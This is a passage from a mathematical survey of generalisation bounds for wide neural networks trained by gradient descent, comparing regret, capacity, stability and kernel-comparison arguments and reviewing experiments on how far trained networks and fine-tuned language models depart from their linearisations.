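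Chen and colleagues allow a few exceptions to the margin. If some displacement of length 1 separates all but a fraction ρ of the examples with margin γ, then ε_ref is at most ε plus order ρR, with R of order (√log(n/δ) + log(1/ε))/γ. Even a few exceptions can add a lot to this bound, because the loss on a misclassified example can be of order R. With γ = 0.1 and the constants in R set to one, R is about 90, and the term 24ρR stays below one half only if ρ is below about 0.02%.

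Noisy data do not always require a huge network. *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (2019) shows that SGD can learn the functions of norm at most M in the tangent kernel's class with about M²/ε² weights and about as many examples. For even polynomials, it bounds the expected risk by the best comparator's risk plus ε, with no extra factor multiplying the comparator's risk. However, the sample size is still of order 1/ε², so this result does not achieve the faster rate.

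The table compares the three results for data with margin γ, leaving out constants and logarithms. For deep networks, γ is the margin with respect to the tangent features of all layers, and R is of order 1/γ.

| Result | Weights trained by SGD | Examples for error rate ε | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gu | all layers | L²/(γ²ε²) | ε⁻¹⁴ times powers of L and 1/γ |
| Ji and Telgarsky | first of two layers | 1/(γ²ε) | 1/γ⁸ |
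| Chen and colleagues | all layers | L²/(γ²ε) | L²²/γ⁸ |

For five layers, the factor L²² alone is about 2 × 10¹⁵. To support the theorem's claim about how the required width grows with n, Chen and colleagues trained five-layer ReLU networks on between 100 and 10,000 CIFAR10 images from two classes and recorded the smallest width that reached zero training error. This width grew roughly like a power of log n, which agrees with the theorem, but the experiment tests only whether a network can fit its training data. The networks were also far narrower than the proof requires, so they may have succeeded for a different reason than the one the proof gives.

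### Random labels

If the labels are coin flips, the margin shrinks as the sample grows. The margin γ₁ is the length of the shortest weighted average of the vectors yᵢφ(xᵢ), where φ(xᵢ) is the tangent feature vector of example i and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. It is therefore at most the length of the equally weighted average, whose terms largely cancel when the signs are random. Each φ(xᵢ) has squared length 1/2, so this average has an expected squared length of 1/(2n).

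Ji and Telgarsky conclude that γ₁ is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9. Their constant is too small, since perpendicular inputs give exactly 1/√(2n), and Markov's inequality, which they use for this step, supports only √(5/n). Even with the corrected constant, the bound never guarantees that the network can predict random labels, because the theorem requires a sample of at least order 1/(γ₁²ε), which is n/(5ε) before further constants. With those constants included, the proof would need about 50 million examples for n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. With that many random labels, the margin would be smaller still and the requirement higher.

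The theorem for deep networks behaves in the same way. Chen and colleagues assume only that examples with different labels lie some minimum distance apart, a condition that random labels can satisfy. A reference function that fits such data may need R of order n^(3/2). The term 8L²R²/n is then of order n², so the bound is vacuous, although a network with width of order n¹² can fit the labels.

### The noisy 2-XOR distribution

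The noisy 2-XOR distribution shows how large the margin can be when the labels do depend on the inputs through a simple rule. The first two of d coordinates are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for label +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for label −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs independent of the label. Dividing every coordinate by √(d − 1) makes the inputs unit vectors, and all 2ᵈ possible inputs are equally likely. No linear classifier classifies every input correctly, because the two pairs for label +1 have the same midpoint as the two for label −1.

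Ji and Telgarsky construct v(w) from the first two coordinates of a neuron's starting vector w. If the first coordinate is larger in absolute value, v(w) points along the first axis with the same sign as that coordinate. Otherwise, it points along the second axis with the opposite sign to the second coordinate.

For an input that starts with (1, 0), neurons whose second coordinate is the larger contribute nothing. Of the rest, those with a positive first coordinate each raise the output by an amount proportional to 1/√(d − 1) when active, and those with a negative one lower it by the same amount. The two groups do not fully cancel, because the first coordinate makes neurons in the positive group slightly more likely to be active. The difference in probability is of order 1/√d, since the other d − 2 coordinates mostly determine whether a neuron is active. The margin is the product of this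 difference and the amount each active neuron contributes, so it is of order 1/d. Ji and Telgarsky prove that it is at least 1/(60d). Evaluating their integral for large d gives about 0.23/d.

The required sample size is therefore of order d²/ε, up to logarithms, for a distribution with 2ᵈ different inputs. This is the best possible for a method with fixed tangent features. Ji and Telgarsky cite a 2018 proof by Wei and colleagues that any classifier based on the infinite-width kernel needs order d² examples. Networks whose features change during training can learn from fewer.

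The distribution also shows that the width must depend on the margin. For any choice of the last d − 2 coordinates, there are four inputs, one for each possible pair of values in the first two. A neuron can be active on some of these four inputs and inactive on others only if one of its first two weights outweighs the combined contribution of the other d − 2, which happens with probability below 2/√(d − 2). If the width is at most √(d − 2)/4, then with probability at least 1/2 every neuron is either active on all four inputs or inactive on all four. The tangent features are then linear on these inputs, so they cannot separate the labels. The width must therefore be at least of order √d, or equivalently 1/√γ.

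This lower limit is far below the width the theorem requires. At d = 100, it rules out only networks with one or two neurons. By the Hoeffding argument, about 19 million neurons are enough for the tangent features to separate 10,000 examples with half the full margin. The formula for M, with the same δ and ε as before, gives about 8 × 10²⁷ neurons. The proof uses nearly all of that width to keep the features from changing during training.

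### Allowing the weights to move further

Later proofs need much less width. For full-batch gradient descent, *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (2023) reduces the factor 1/γ⁸ to 1/γ⁴ for two-layer networks, and Li and colleagues reduce the factor L²² to L¹⁶ for deep networks.

The largest reduction for one-pass SGD is due to Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*. He trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss and needs a width of only (64 ln(n/δ)/γ)². With probability at least 1 − 7δ, the best iterate then has an error rate of at most

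8 ln(1/δ)/n + 2560/(γ²n).

For γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, an error rate of 10% requires about 2.6 million examples and 150 million neurons. The earlier theorem required about 10¹⁵ neurons for the same error rate. The comparison is rough because the two papers define the margin slightly differently, and the new theorem does not identify the best iterate.

The proof again expands the squared distance to a comparator and uses the Perceptron argument to bound the sum of slopes. This directly bounds the error rate, so the proof does not require a bound on the loss. It also avoids counting flipped neurons. The weights may move by up to γ√m/80, which grows with the width but is a small fraction of their initial norm, of order √m. With the largest permitted step size, a single update can take a wide network out of the region where the usual near-linear analysis applies.

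Telgarsky applies the theorem to 2-sparse parity, which is closely related to noisy 2-XOR. The label is the product of two of the d input signs. The margin is again of order 1/d, so the required width falls from order d⁸ to order d². The sample size stays at d²/ε because the guarantee still depends on the margin of the tangent features at initialisation, even though the weights no longer have to stay near their initial values.

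## Training that reuses the data

Training usually goes over the same examples many times. A wide network is still almost linear near its starting weights. The regret bound also still holds, because it makes no assumption about where the losses come from. But the online-to-batch conversion fails as soon as an example is repeated.

### Where the conversion fails

In one-pass SGD, the error dₜ = risk(wₜ) − ℓₜ(wₜ) has mean zero given the past. At step n + 1, a second pass returns to (x₁, y₁), and wₙ₊₁ already depends on this example. The loss of wₙ₊₁ on it is therefore fixed given the past. The error dₙ₊₁ is usually positive, because SGD has already lowered the loss on that example. Such errors can add up in proportion to the number of steps, so the martingale bounds no longer apply.

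Suppose a linear model with squared loss (1 − z)² starts with all outputs at zero, and the n training examples have perpendicular tangent features of length 1 and coin-flip labels. During the first pass, the loss on each example is 1 just before its update. With η = 1/4, the update raises z on that example from 0 to 1/2, and updates on other examples do not change it. The loss is therefore 0.25 on the second pass and 0.0625 on the third. After ten passes the average running loss is 0.13, yet every iterate has a risk of at least 1, because no predictor of coin flips can do better.

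The online-to-batch conversion cannot apply to repeated passes over the same data, because repetition would then tighten the risk bound without adding information. With D = G = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound on the average regret falls from 0.01 after one pass to 0.001 after a hundred.

Many theorems apply to a version of SGD that draws one of the n training examples at random, with replacement, at every step. Repeats begin within the first n steps, and by step n a draw has about a 63% chance of being a repeat. Given the training set and the earlier draws, the loss on a random draw is an unbiased estimate of the training loss, not of the risk. Near-linearity can still explain why the training loss falls, but we need another way to get from training loss to risk.

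### Capacity: the functions within reach

One way is to return to uniform convergence, but with a much smaller class of functions. If the weights provably stay within some distance of their starting values, the class only has to contain the networks within that distance. Its flexibility on inputs x₁, …, xₙ is its Rademacher complexity,

Rad = E[ sup_f (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where the εᵢ are independent random signs and f ranges over the class. For a loss between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant ρ, a standard theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

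risk ≤ training loss + 2ρ · Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The class must not depend on the training set, so we need a limit on the distance that we can state in advance.

For functions linear in the tangent features with total displacement at most R, the displacement that correlates best with the random signs εᵢ points along Σᵢ εᵢφ(xᵢ), so the Rademacher complexity is R/n times the expected length of that sum. The cross terms in the squared length average to zero. For the two-layer ReLU network, whose features have squared length 1/2, the complexity is therefore at most R/√(2n). This bound is 0.07 for R = 10 and n = 10,000, whereas the random-label experiment suggested a value close to 1 for a whole architecture.

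Ji and Telgarsky apply this idea to full-batch gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network, under the same margin assumption as in their one-pass theorem. They bound the complexity neuron by neuron, without linearising the network. If a neuron's weights stay within r of their starting values, its output before the activation has complexity at most r/√n, and applying ReLU cannot increase this. The network adds up m neurons with coefficients ±1/√m, so its complexity is at most r√m/√n. Their training analysis gives r = 4λ/(γ√m), where λ is of order 1/γ up to logarithms. Substituting this value cancels the width m and bounds the network's complexity by 4λ/(γ√n).

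With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the error rate is then at most

2ε + 4λ/(γ√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where ε is the target for the training loss. The bound covers the iterate with the lowest training loss among the first 2λ²/(ηε), which the user can identify, unlike a good iterate of one-pass SGD. An error rate of ε takes a sample of order 1/(γ⁴ε²), compared with 1/(γ²ε) for one pass. For γ = 0.1, an error rate of 10% and 80% confidence, the explicit constants require about 65 billion examples instead of 51 million.

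Part of this difference comes from using only the Lipschitz property. The complexity term is then of order 1/√n even if the training loss is zero. For a smooth loss, Srebro and colleagues' version of the theorem bounds the gap between risk and training loss by roughly

√(training loss) · Rad + Rad²,

leaving out logarithms and a term for the range of the loss. When the training loss is close to zero, only the square of the complexity remains, which is of order 1/n. Ji and Telgarsky remark that this would reduce their sample size to order 1/(γ⁴ε), but with large constants and a more complicated bound. They leave a clean version as an open question.

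### A 1/n rate for deep ReLU classification

In October 2025, Li and colleagues used the smooth-loss theorem to obtain a 1/n rate for deep ReLU networks trained by full-batch gradient descent with the logistic loss. If the tangent features separate the training examples with margin γ, the average risk of the iterates is at most of order

L⁶/(γ²n),

up to logarithms. The step size is at most of order 1/L, and ηT is of order n, where T is the number of steps. At a constant step size, this means about n passes over the data. The dependence on n and γ is the best possible up to logarithms. Chen and colleagues' earlier capacity bound for deep networks had a rate of only 1/√n.

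Most of the factor L⁶ comes from the range of the loss, not from the Rademacher complexity. The smooth-loss theorem contains the largest loss any network in the class can have on any input, divided by n. Li and colleagues bound this loss by L⁴ times the squared radius of the class, which is of order L²/γ². With L = 5 and γ = 0.1, L⁶/γ² is about 1.6 million, so the bound is uninformative unless n is well above that. The corresponding one-pass bound on the error rate grows only as L².

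The proof must also control the network over the whole input sphere, whereas the online-to-batch argument requires near-linearity only at the training inputs. Li and colleagues cover the sphere with a fine grid and prove their estimates at every grid point. The number of points grows exponentially with the input dimension d and the depth, but it affects the required width only through its logarithm. This avoids the exponential dependence on depth in earlier estimates of how much a deep network's output can change near initialisation.

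The width that Li and colleagues emphasise, of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, is enough to drive the training loss down, but their risk theorem requires a width about n³d times as large. The factor n³ brings the linearisation error below 1/√n, as in Theorem 3.3. For n = 10,000, L = 5 and γ = 0.1, the risk theorem requires a width of about 10³¹d.

The researchers tested the rate on the noisy 2-XOR distribution, where it predicts a test error proportional to d²/n. Two-layer networks with 128 neurons had a test error of about 0.15d²/n, both when n varied at d = 6 and when d varied at n = 64. The agreement is encouraging, but the test is small. At d = 6 the distribution has only 64 different inputs, so 64 random examples include about 63% of them.

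### Stability: replacing one example

Another approach asks how much the trained network depends on any single example. Let W be the weights trained on the original set, and W⁽ⁱ⁾ the weights after we replace example i by a fresh one, z̃ᵢ. Write ℓ(W; z) for the loss of W on an example z. Then

E[risk(W) − training loss(W)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(W; z̃ᵢ) − ℓ(W⁽ⁱ⁾; z̃ᵢ)].

On the right, W was not trained on z̃ᵢ, so its expected loss on z̃ᵢ is its risk. W⁽ⁱ⁾ was trained on z̃ᵢ, so its expected loss on that point equals the expected training loss of W. The identity measures exactly the dependence that invalidates online-to-batch conversion, and the generalisation gap is small if the two training runs end close together.

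For a smooth convex loss, a gradient step of moderate size never moves two weight vectors further apart. If two runs of full-batch gradient descent start from the same weights and their datasets differ in one example, only that example can separate them, and it contributes 1/n of each gradient. If no example's gradient is longer than G, the runs are at most 2GηT/n apart after T steps of size η. With G = 1, ηT = 100 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.02.

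Without convexity, each step can also amplify the existing distance. If we knew only that the loss was β-smooth, each step of size η = 1/(2β) could multiply the distance by 1.5, and a hundred steps could multiply it by about 10¹⁷. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) avoided this by shrinking the step size like 1/t. Those step sizes add up to only about 10 after 10,000 iterations, which is too little to guarantee a small training loss.

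Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks without the Neural Tangent Kernel*, allow a constant step size because the training loss of a wide network is weakly convex, meaning that it curves downwards only slightly. They study two-layer networks with a smooth, bounded activation and squared loss, trained by full-batch gradient descent. The downward curvature between the two runs is at most of order 1/√m times the larger of 1 and the distance between them. They bound that distance by a multiple of √(ηT). The amplification over the whole run is then at most a constant if m is at least of order (ηT)³, which is a million for ηT = 100.

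Richards and Kuzborskij average over training sets, and the squared loss is self-bounding, so their bound on the expected squared distance between the runs is proportional to the sum of the training losses over the steps of gradient descent. The bound is worse when gradient descent fits the labels slowly, so Zhang and colleagues' objection to uniform stability, that it does not depend on the labels, does not apply here.

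Combining stability with the training analysis, they bound the expected risk of the last iterate by

(1 + C(ηT/n)(1 + ηT/n)) · E[ min_W { training loss(W) + O(‖W − W₁‖²/(ηT)) } ].

Here W₁ is the starting point and C is a constant. As in the reference-class theorem, the minimum is small when some network fits the data with weights close to W₁, but here it is taken over actual networks rather than their linearisations. The bound covers the last iterate because full-batch gradient descent with a small enough step size lowers the training loss at every step.

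With noisy labels, longer training lowers the penalty on distance but raises the factor in front. Suppose some network at a fixed distance from the start has the lowest possible risk. Choosing ηT of order √n then balances the two effects and brings the expected risk within order 1/√n of that minimum, a guarantee that requires stopping early.

The full theorem requires a width m of order (ηT)⁵, which is 10¹⁰ when ηT = 100. The proof does not use the NTK, but the network is nearly linear at such widths. The weights move at most about √(ηT) = 10, so the linearisation error for a smooth activation is of order ηT/√m = 0.001.

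In *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei, Jin and Ying (2022) reduce the required width to order (ηT)³ by bounding more tightly how far the iterates travel. In the regret argument, the iterates can move far from a comparator only if their losses fall below the comparator's. This can happen on the training set because the iterates may fit noise. But if the comparator has the lowest risk of any network, no iterate can have a lower risk, so any advantage on the training set must come from the gap between training loss and risk, which stability bounds. The expected squared distance therefore stays bounded for ηT of order √n, whereas Richards and Kuzborskij's bound allows it to grow like ηT.

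| Labels | ηT | Excess risk | Width, Richards and Kuzborskij | Width, Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | √n | 1/√n | n^(5/2), or 10¹⁰ at n = 10,000 | n^(3/2), or 10⁶ |
| Fitted exactly by some network | n | 1/n | n⁵, or 10²⁰ | n³, or 10¹² |

Lei and colleagues also cover SGD that samples at random from the training set, for a number of steps of order n. In the noisy case with n = 10,000, SGD computes about 10,000 gradients, while full-batch gradient descent needs about a million to achieve the same rate. The SGD bound applies only to the average risk of the iterates, because a single noisy step can raise the training loss.

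All these stability bounds hold in expectation over the training set and depend on second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack at their kinks. For deep networks with smooth activations, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 bound by Taheri and co-authors, which is of order e^(O(L))/(γ²n). It requires a width of order 1/γ^(6L+4), which is 10³⁴ for five layers (L = 5) and a margin of γ = 0.1.

### Kernel comparison: inheriting a known rate

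The remaining approach does not bound the gap between training loss and risk for the network at all. It shows that the network's predictions stay close to those of gradient descent with the NTK, and then uses existing theorems about kernel methods, which already allow repeated data. For squared loss, kernel gradient descent starts at g₁ = 0 and updates a function directly:

gₜ₊₁(x) = gₜ(x) − (η/n) Σᵢ (gₜ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) k(xᵢ, x).

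Two papers from June 2026 do this for deep regression. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers ReLU networks. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, by largely the same group, covers smooth, bounded activations. Both assume unit-length inputs and targets between −1 and 1. They fix the output layer and initialise the last hidden layer's neurons in cancelling pairs, as Cao and colleagues do for two-layer networks.

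The pairing also removes the tangent features of the earlier layers, because a change in an earlier layer affects both members of a pair equally and their opposite output signs cancel the effect. The kernel therefore contains only the last hidden layer's features. Training still updates every layer, but at the start the earlier layers act as fixed random features.

Two exponents describe how hard the regression problem is. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the kernel under the input distribution. The capacity exponent α, between 0 and 1, satisfies

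Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ) ≤ c · λ^(−α) for every λ > 0,

where c is a constant. The sum roughly counts the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues above λ. The condition always holds with α = 1, and a smaller α means a simpler kernel. The exponent β > 0 describes the target function and plays the role of r in Cao and colleagues' one-pass theorem for squared loss. (It is unrelated to the smoothness constant of a loss.) If cᵢ is the target's coefficient on eigenfunction i, then Σᵢ cᵢ²/λᵢ^(2β) must be finite.

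The rate follows from a short calculation. After T steps of size η, kernel gradient descent has learned mainly the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues above 1/(ηT). The part of the target that it has not learned contributes an error of order (ηT)^(−2β). It has also fitted noise along roughly (ηT)^α eigenfunctions, which contributes (ηT)^α/n. The two are equal when ηT = n^(1/(2β+α)), and the excess risk is then of order

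n^(−2β/(2β+α)).

This is the minimax rate, meaning no method can guarantee a faster one for every problem with these exponents. Both papers prove this rate for networks, up to logarithmic factors, whenever 2β + α > 1.

| β | α | ηT at n = 10,000 | Excess risk at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 464 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 40 | 0.0006 |

Small values of α may be rare in high dimensions. The ReLU paper cites a result that, for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, the eigenvalues of the two-layer ReLU kernel decay like i^(−d/(d−1)). This corresponds to α = (d − 1)/d, which is 0.99 for inputs with 100 coordinates.

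### The gap between network and kernel

The network must stay close enough to the kernel method to inherit the rate. Both proofs compare the network with its linearisation, then the linearisation with gradient descent using the finite network's kernel, and then that method with gradient descent using the infinite-width kernel. The last comparison uses the fact that if two kernels differ by at most κ at every pair of inputs, the predictions differ by at most order (ηT)²κ. Since κ is of order m^(−1/2) for smooth activations and m^(−1/6) for ReLU, the squared prediction difference contributes a term of order (ηT)⁴/m or (ηT)⁴/m^(1/3), respectively, to the risk. For full-batch gradient descent, the other comparisons add no larger power of ηT or of 1/m.

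The network must be wide enough that this contribution is no larger than the kernel's excess risk. For full-batch training, this requires a width of order n^((2β+4)/(2β+α)) with smooth activations and the cube of that, n^((6β+12)/(2β+α)), with ReLU. With β = 1/2, α = 1 and n = 10,000, these widths are 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰, ignoring factors of dimension and depth.

The ReLU result, however, scales better with the depth L. Its width requirement has a factor of at least L¹⁴, while the smooth result has a factor Cᴸ, with an unspecified constant C, in both the width requirement and the risk bound. The polynomial factor in the ReLU result comes from the same sort of covering argument that Li and colleagues use.

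Both papers also cover the last iterate of SGD when it draws examples at random from the training set, in expectation over the draws. Gradient noise adds an error of order η, up to logarithmic factors, so SGD has to take smaller steps and more of them. The number of steps is n^((2β+1)/(2β+α)), which equals n, or a single pass, when α = 1. For β = 1/2, α = 1/2 and n = 10,000, it is about 215,000 steps, or 22 passes.

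Nitanda and Suzuki's theorem also reaches the optimal rate, with only one pass over the data, but it is limited to two-layer networks and β between 1/2 and 1. The newer theorems also cover targets with β below 1/2. A finite displacement may not be able to represent such a target exactly. In that case D is infinite and a regret bound against an exact comparator is useless, but longer training can keep improving the approximation. For β = 1/4 and α = 3/4, the newer theorems give an excess risk of order 0.025 after about six passes over 10,000 examples.

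The paper on smooth activations includes a small experiment that uses full-batch gradient descent to learn a simple quadratic function of five inputs. As the width rises from 64 to 512, the network's predictions and test error move closer to those of the infinite-width kernel. This supports the predicted direction of the effect at widths far below those in the theorem. But a network that follows the kernel this closely also shares its weaknesses, such as the difficulty learning a single ReLU neuron that Yehudai and Shamir identified.

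### The arguments side by side

The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and, for the kernel results, factors of depth and dimension. The stability rows assume that labels are noisy and that the best network is at a fixed distance from the initialisation. Cao and Gu's bound is a multiple of the lowest training loss in the reference class plus other terms, and the table gives the rate for only those other terms.

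| Argument | Main assumption | Passes allowed | Loss | Width | Rate | Iterate covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion, Cao and Gu | a reference function fits the labels | one | logistic | n⁷ | 1/√n | random iterate |
| Conversion, Ji and Telgarsky | margin γ, two layers | one | logistic | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) | random iterate |
| Capacity, Ji and Telgarsky | margin γ, two layers | many, full batch | logistic | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) | lowest training loss |
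| Capacity, Li and colleagues | margin γ, deep ReLU | about n, full batch | logistic | n³dL¹⁶/γ⁸ | L⁶/(γ²n) | average over iterates |
| Stability, Richards and Kuzborskij | smooth activation, two layers | about √n, full batch | squared | n^(5/2) | 1/√n | last |
| Stability, Lei and colleagues | smooth activation, two layers | about √n for full batch; order n random draws for SGD | squared | n^(3/2) | 1/√n | last for full batch, average for SGD |
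| Kernel, Zhou and colleagues, ReLU | exponents α and β, deep | n^(1/(2β+α)) for full batch; n^((1−α)/(2β+α)) for SGD | squared | n^((6β+12)/(2β+α)) | n^(−2β/(2β+α)) | last |
| Kernel, Zhou and colleagues, smooth | exponents α and β, deep | same as for ReLU | squared | n^((2β+4)/(2β+α)) for full batch; n^((2β+5)/(2β+α)) for SGD | n^(−2β/(2β+α)) | last |

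## How far trained networks depart from the linear picture

The theorems so far cover networks wide enough to stay almost linear throughout training. We can find out only by measurement whether the networks people use in practice do too, but mathematicians can prove what a learner loses by staying almost linear.

### Networks that follow their linearisation

The most favourable measurements are from 2019. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained networks alongside their linearisations. One was a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, which learned to tell two classes apart from 256 CIFAR-10 images. Its outputs, individual weights and losses stayed close to those of the linear model throughout training. They found similar agreement for a wide residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10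 images. (A residual network has shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output.)

In smaller ReLU networks trained on 128 handwritten digits, the relative change in the tangent kernel shrank roughly as 1/m. This is much faster than the worst-case analysis for ReLU suggests, so the proofs probably assume far larger widths than near-linearity requires.

These experiments used small step sizes, and the error of the linear approximation grew with the number of examples. With cross-entropy, the multiclass logistic loss, the approximation could become much worse late in training. Lee and colleagues concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may be near-linear, but added that some layers of modern networks may be far from linear.

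### The gap in accuracy

If practical networks were near-linear, linear models with the same tangent features would classify about as well. Two groups tested this with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

Chizat and colleagues forced standard architectures to behave linearly by multiplying their output by 10⁷. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) showed how to compute the exact tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. They compared this kernel with ordinary networks of 1,024 channels, trained without data augmentation or batch normalisation. Some of their architectures use pooling, which averages each channel over the image before the last layer.

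| Architecture | Source | Test accuracy, linearised or kernel | Test accuracy, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 7 times the usual width | Chizat and colleagues | 56.7% | 91.0% |
| VGG-11, 8 times the usual width | Chizat and colleagues | 61.7% | 89.7% |
| 11 layers with pooling | Arora and colleagues | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| 21 layers without pooling | Arora and colleagues | 64.1% | 75.6% |
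| 4 layers without pooling | Arora and colleagues | 65.5% | 60.2% |

The gaps of about 30 points in the first two rows overstate the accuracy lost to linearity. The linearised networks classified only 55% and 61% of their training images correctly, although they had more than enough weights to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that gradient descent makes very slow progress in many directions. Solving directly for the kernel predictor avoids this problem, and the best kernel came within about six points of the best trained network. In the shallower architectures without pooling, the kernel did better than the trained network.

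Chizat and colleagues also ran a cleaner test on synthetic data with 100 input coordinates. They trained a two-layer network to imitate another network with only three hidden neurons. At large widths, the test error was high when the output was scaled by 1/√m, which makes wide networks near-linear, but stayed close to zero when the output was scaled by 1/m, which lets the features change.

### How the tangent kernel changes during training

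Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured when networks depart from the linear picture. They trained ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for up to 200 epochs (passes over the data). At various points in training, they replaced the network with its linearisation at the current weights and trained only the linear model from then on.

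Linearising the network after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearising it at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs matched full training. The tangent kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs and then at a slow, steady rate. In those early epochs, ordinary training beat linearised training even with a very small step size, so large step sizes were not the only cause of the gap.

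Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, studied how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. The task was to distinguish dogs from horses in synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10. Each method's test error was roughly proportional to n^(−b), where n is the training set size and the exponent b differed between methods.

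| Method | Exponent b | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained convolutional network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Tangent features of the actual network at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times |

A difference in exponents means that the accuracy gap widens with more data, whereas a gap at one sample size could reflect a poor choice of settings. The difference in exponents persisted when Vyas and colleagues varied the width from 16 to 1,024 channels, lowered the learning rate tenfold or used full-batch gradient descent. They used the scaling under which wide networks provably approach the kernel. With 4,000 training images, increasing the width first lowered the network's error and then raised it towards the kernel's.

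They also disputed the idea that the kernel changes quickly and then stabilises. On logarithmic scales, the kernel's test error fell at a constant rate through most of training. The two sets of measurements are compatible, since a steady decline on logarithmic scales looks fast at first and then slow on linear ones.

In one run on 64,000 images, the network and its initial linearisation behaved alike for only about half an epoch, so even one-pass SGD would have taken this network out of the near-linear region.

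*Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) tracks the tangent kernel of networks that physicists use to infer how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. The kernel changes substantially early in training, then its eigenvalues stabilise and the loss falls smoothly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also describes practical networks as often far from the linear limit.

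*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues against calling even infinitely wide networks "lazy", because a hidden layer as a whole still changes although each neuron barely moves. This is compatible with near-linearity because the change is small relative to the layer's output. In the earlier two-layer example with 10,000 neurons, moving the weights a distance of 1 changes the vector of hidden outputs by about 1, while the vector's length is about 71. The relative change is therefore about 1.4%, and it shrinks as the width grows.

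### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on a large dataset and trains it further, usually on a much smaller dataset for a particular task. It may be closer to linear than training from scratch, because pretraining can bring the network's starting outputs close to their targets. Chizat and colleagues predict linear behaviour when a number κ is small, and κ is proportional to the distance between those outputs and the targets.

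*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for language models that fill in missing words. To classify a film review, for example, one can append "It was" and a blank, and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The task then resembles pretraining, and a good model nearly solves it before fine-tuning. The slope of the loss is therefore small at the start, so fine-tuning moves the weights little. The usual alternative, adding a new output layer with random weights, removes this advantage.

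"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" tested its theory on 14 language tasks. A kernel built from the pretrained network's gradients performed well only with a meaningful prompt, and in those cases it often described the course of fine-tuning too. Prompt-based fine-tuning is therefore often, but not always, close to linear.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) encourage near-linear behaviour by penalising the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains only small low-rank additions to the weight matrices. The table shows the results for classifying the sentiment of sentences. The KL divergence measures how much the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities differ from those of its linearised counterpart.

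| Penalty strength | Distance moved | Difference in outputs | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.54 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 0.55 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 89.3% |

The paper's title is stronger than these figures justify. A penalty of 10 reduces the distance moved by 87% but the difference in outputs by only 17%, and weaker penalties increase that difference. Part of the difference may arise because the two models train separately and end at different weights. The more recent *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) still applies the kernel view to LLaMA-3-8B and includes an empirical check that fine-tuning stays close to linear.

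When fine-tuning is near-linear, the loss is almost convex around the starting weights, which is the premise the regret argument depends on most. The pretrained weights can replace the random start in the regret bound and the online-to-batch conversion, provided that the fine-tuning examples are independent of them. That independence fails if the examples were already in the pretraining data. But Cao and Gu's Lemma 4.1 requires random Gaussian weights, so for a pretrained network we would have to measure the linearisation error instead of deriving it from the width.

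Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' experiments still violate other premises of the bound. They ran for up to ten epochs, which rules out the plain online-to-batch conversion, and used AdamW, a variant of Adam, instead of SGD. Fine-tuning datasets can also be too small for a useful bound. Malladi and colleagues set out to explain why a couple of dozen examples can be enough, but with 24 examples the Azuma-Hoeffding term alone is 0.5 at 95% confidence. A theorem of this kind could then guarantee nothing better than guessing between two classes, however linear the network is.

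### What fixed features cannot learn

A short calculation shows how keeping the features fixed limits what a kernel method can learn. Suppose there are N possible target functions, each with mean square 1 and uncorrelated under the input distribution. A kernel method trained on n examples returns a combination of the n functions k(xᵢ, ·), plus the network's fixed initial output. The labels affect only the coefficients.

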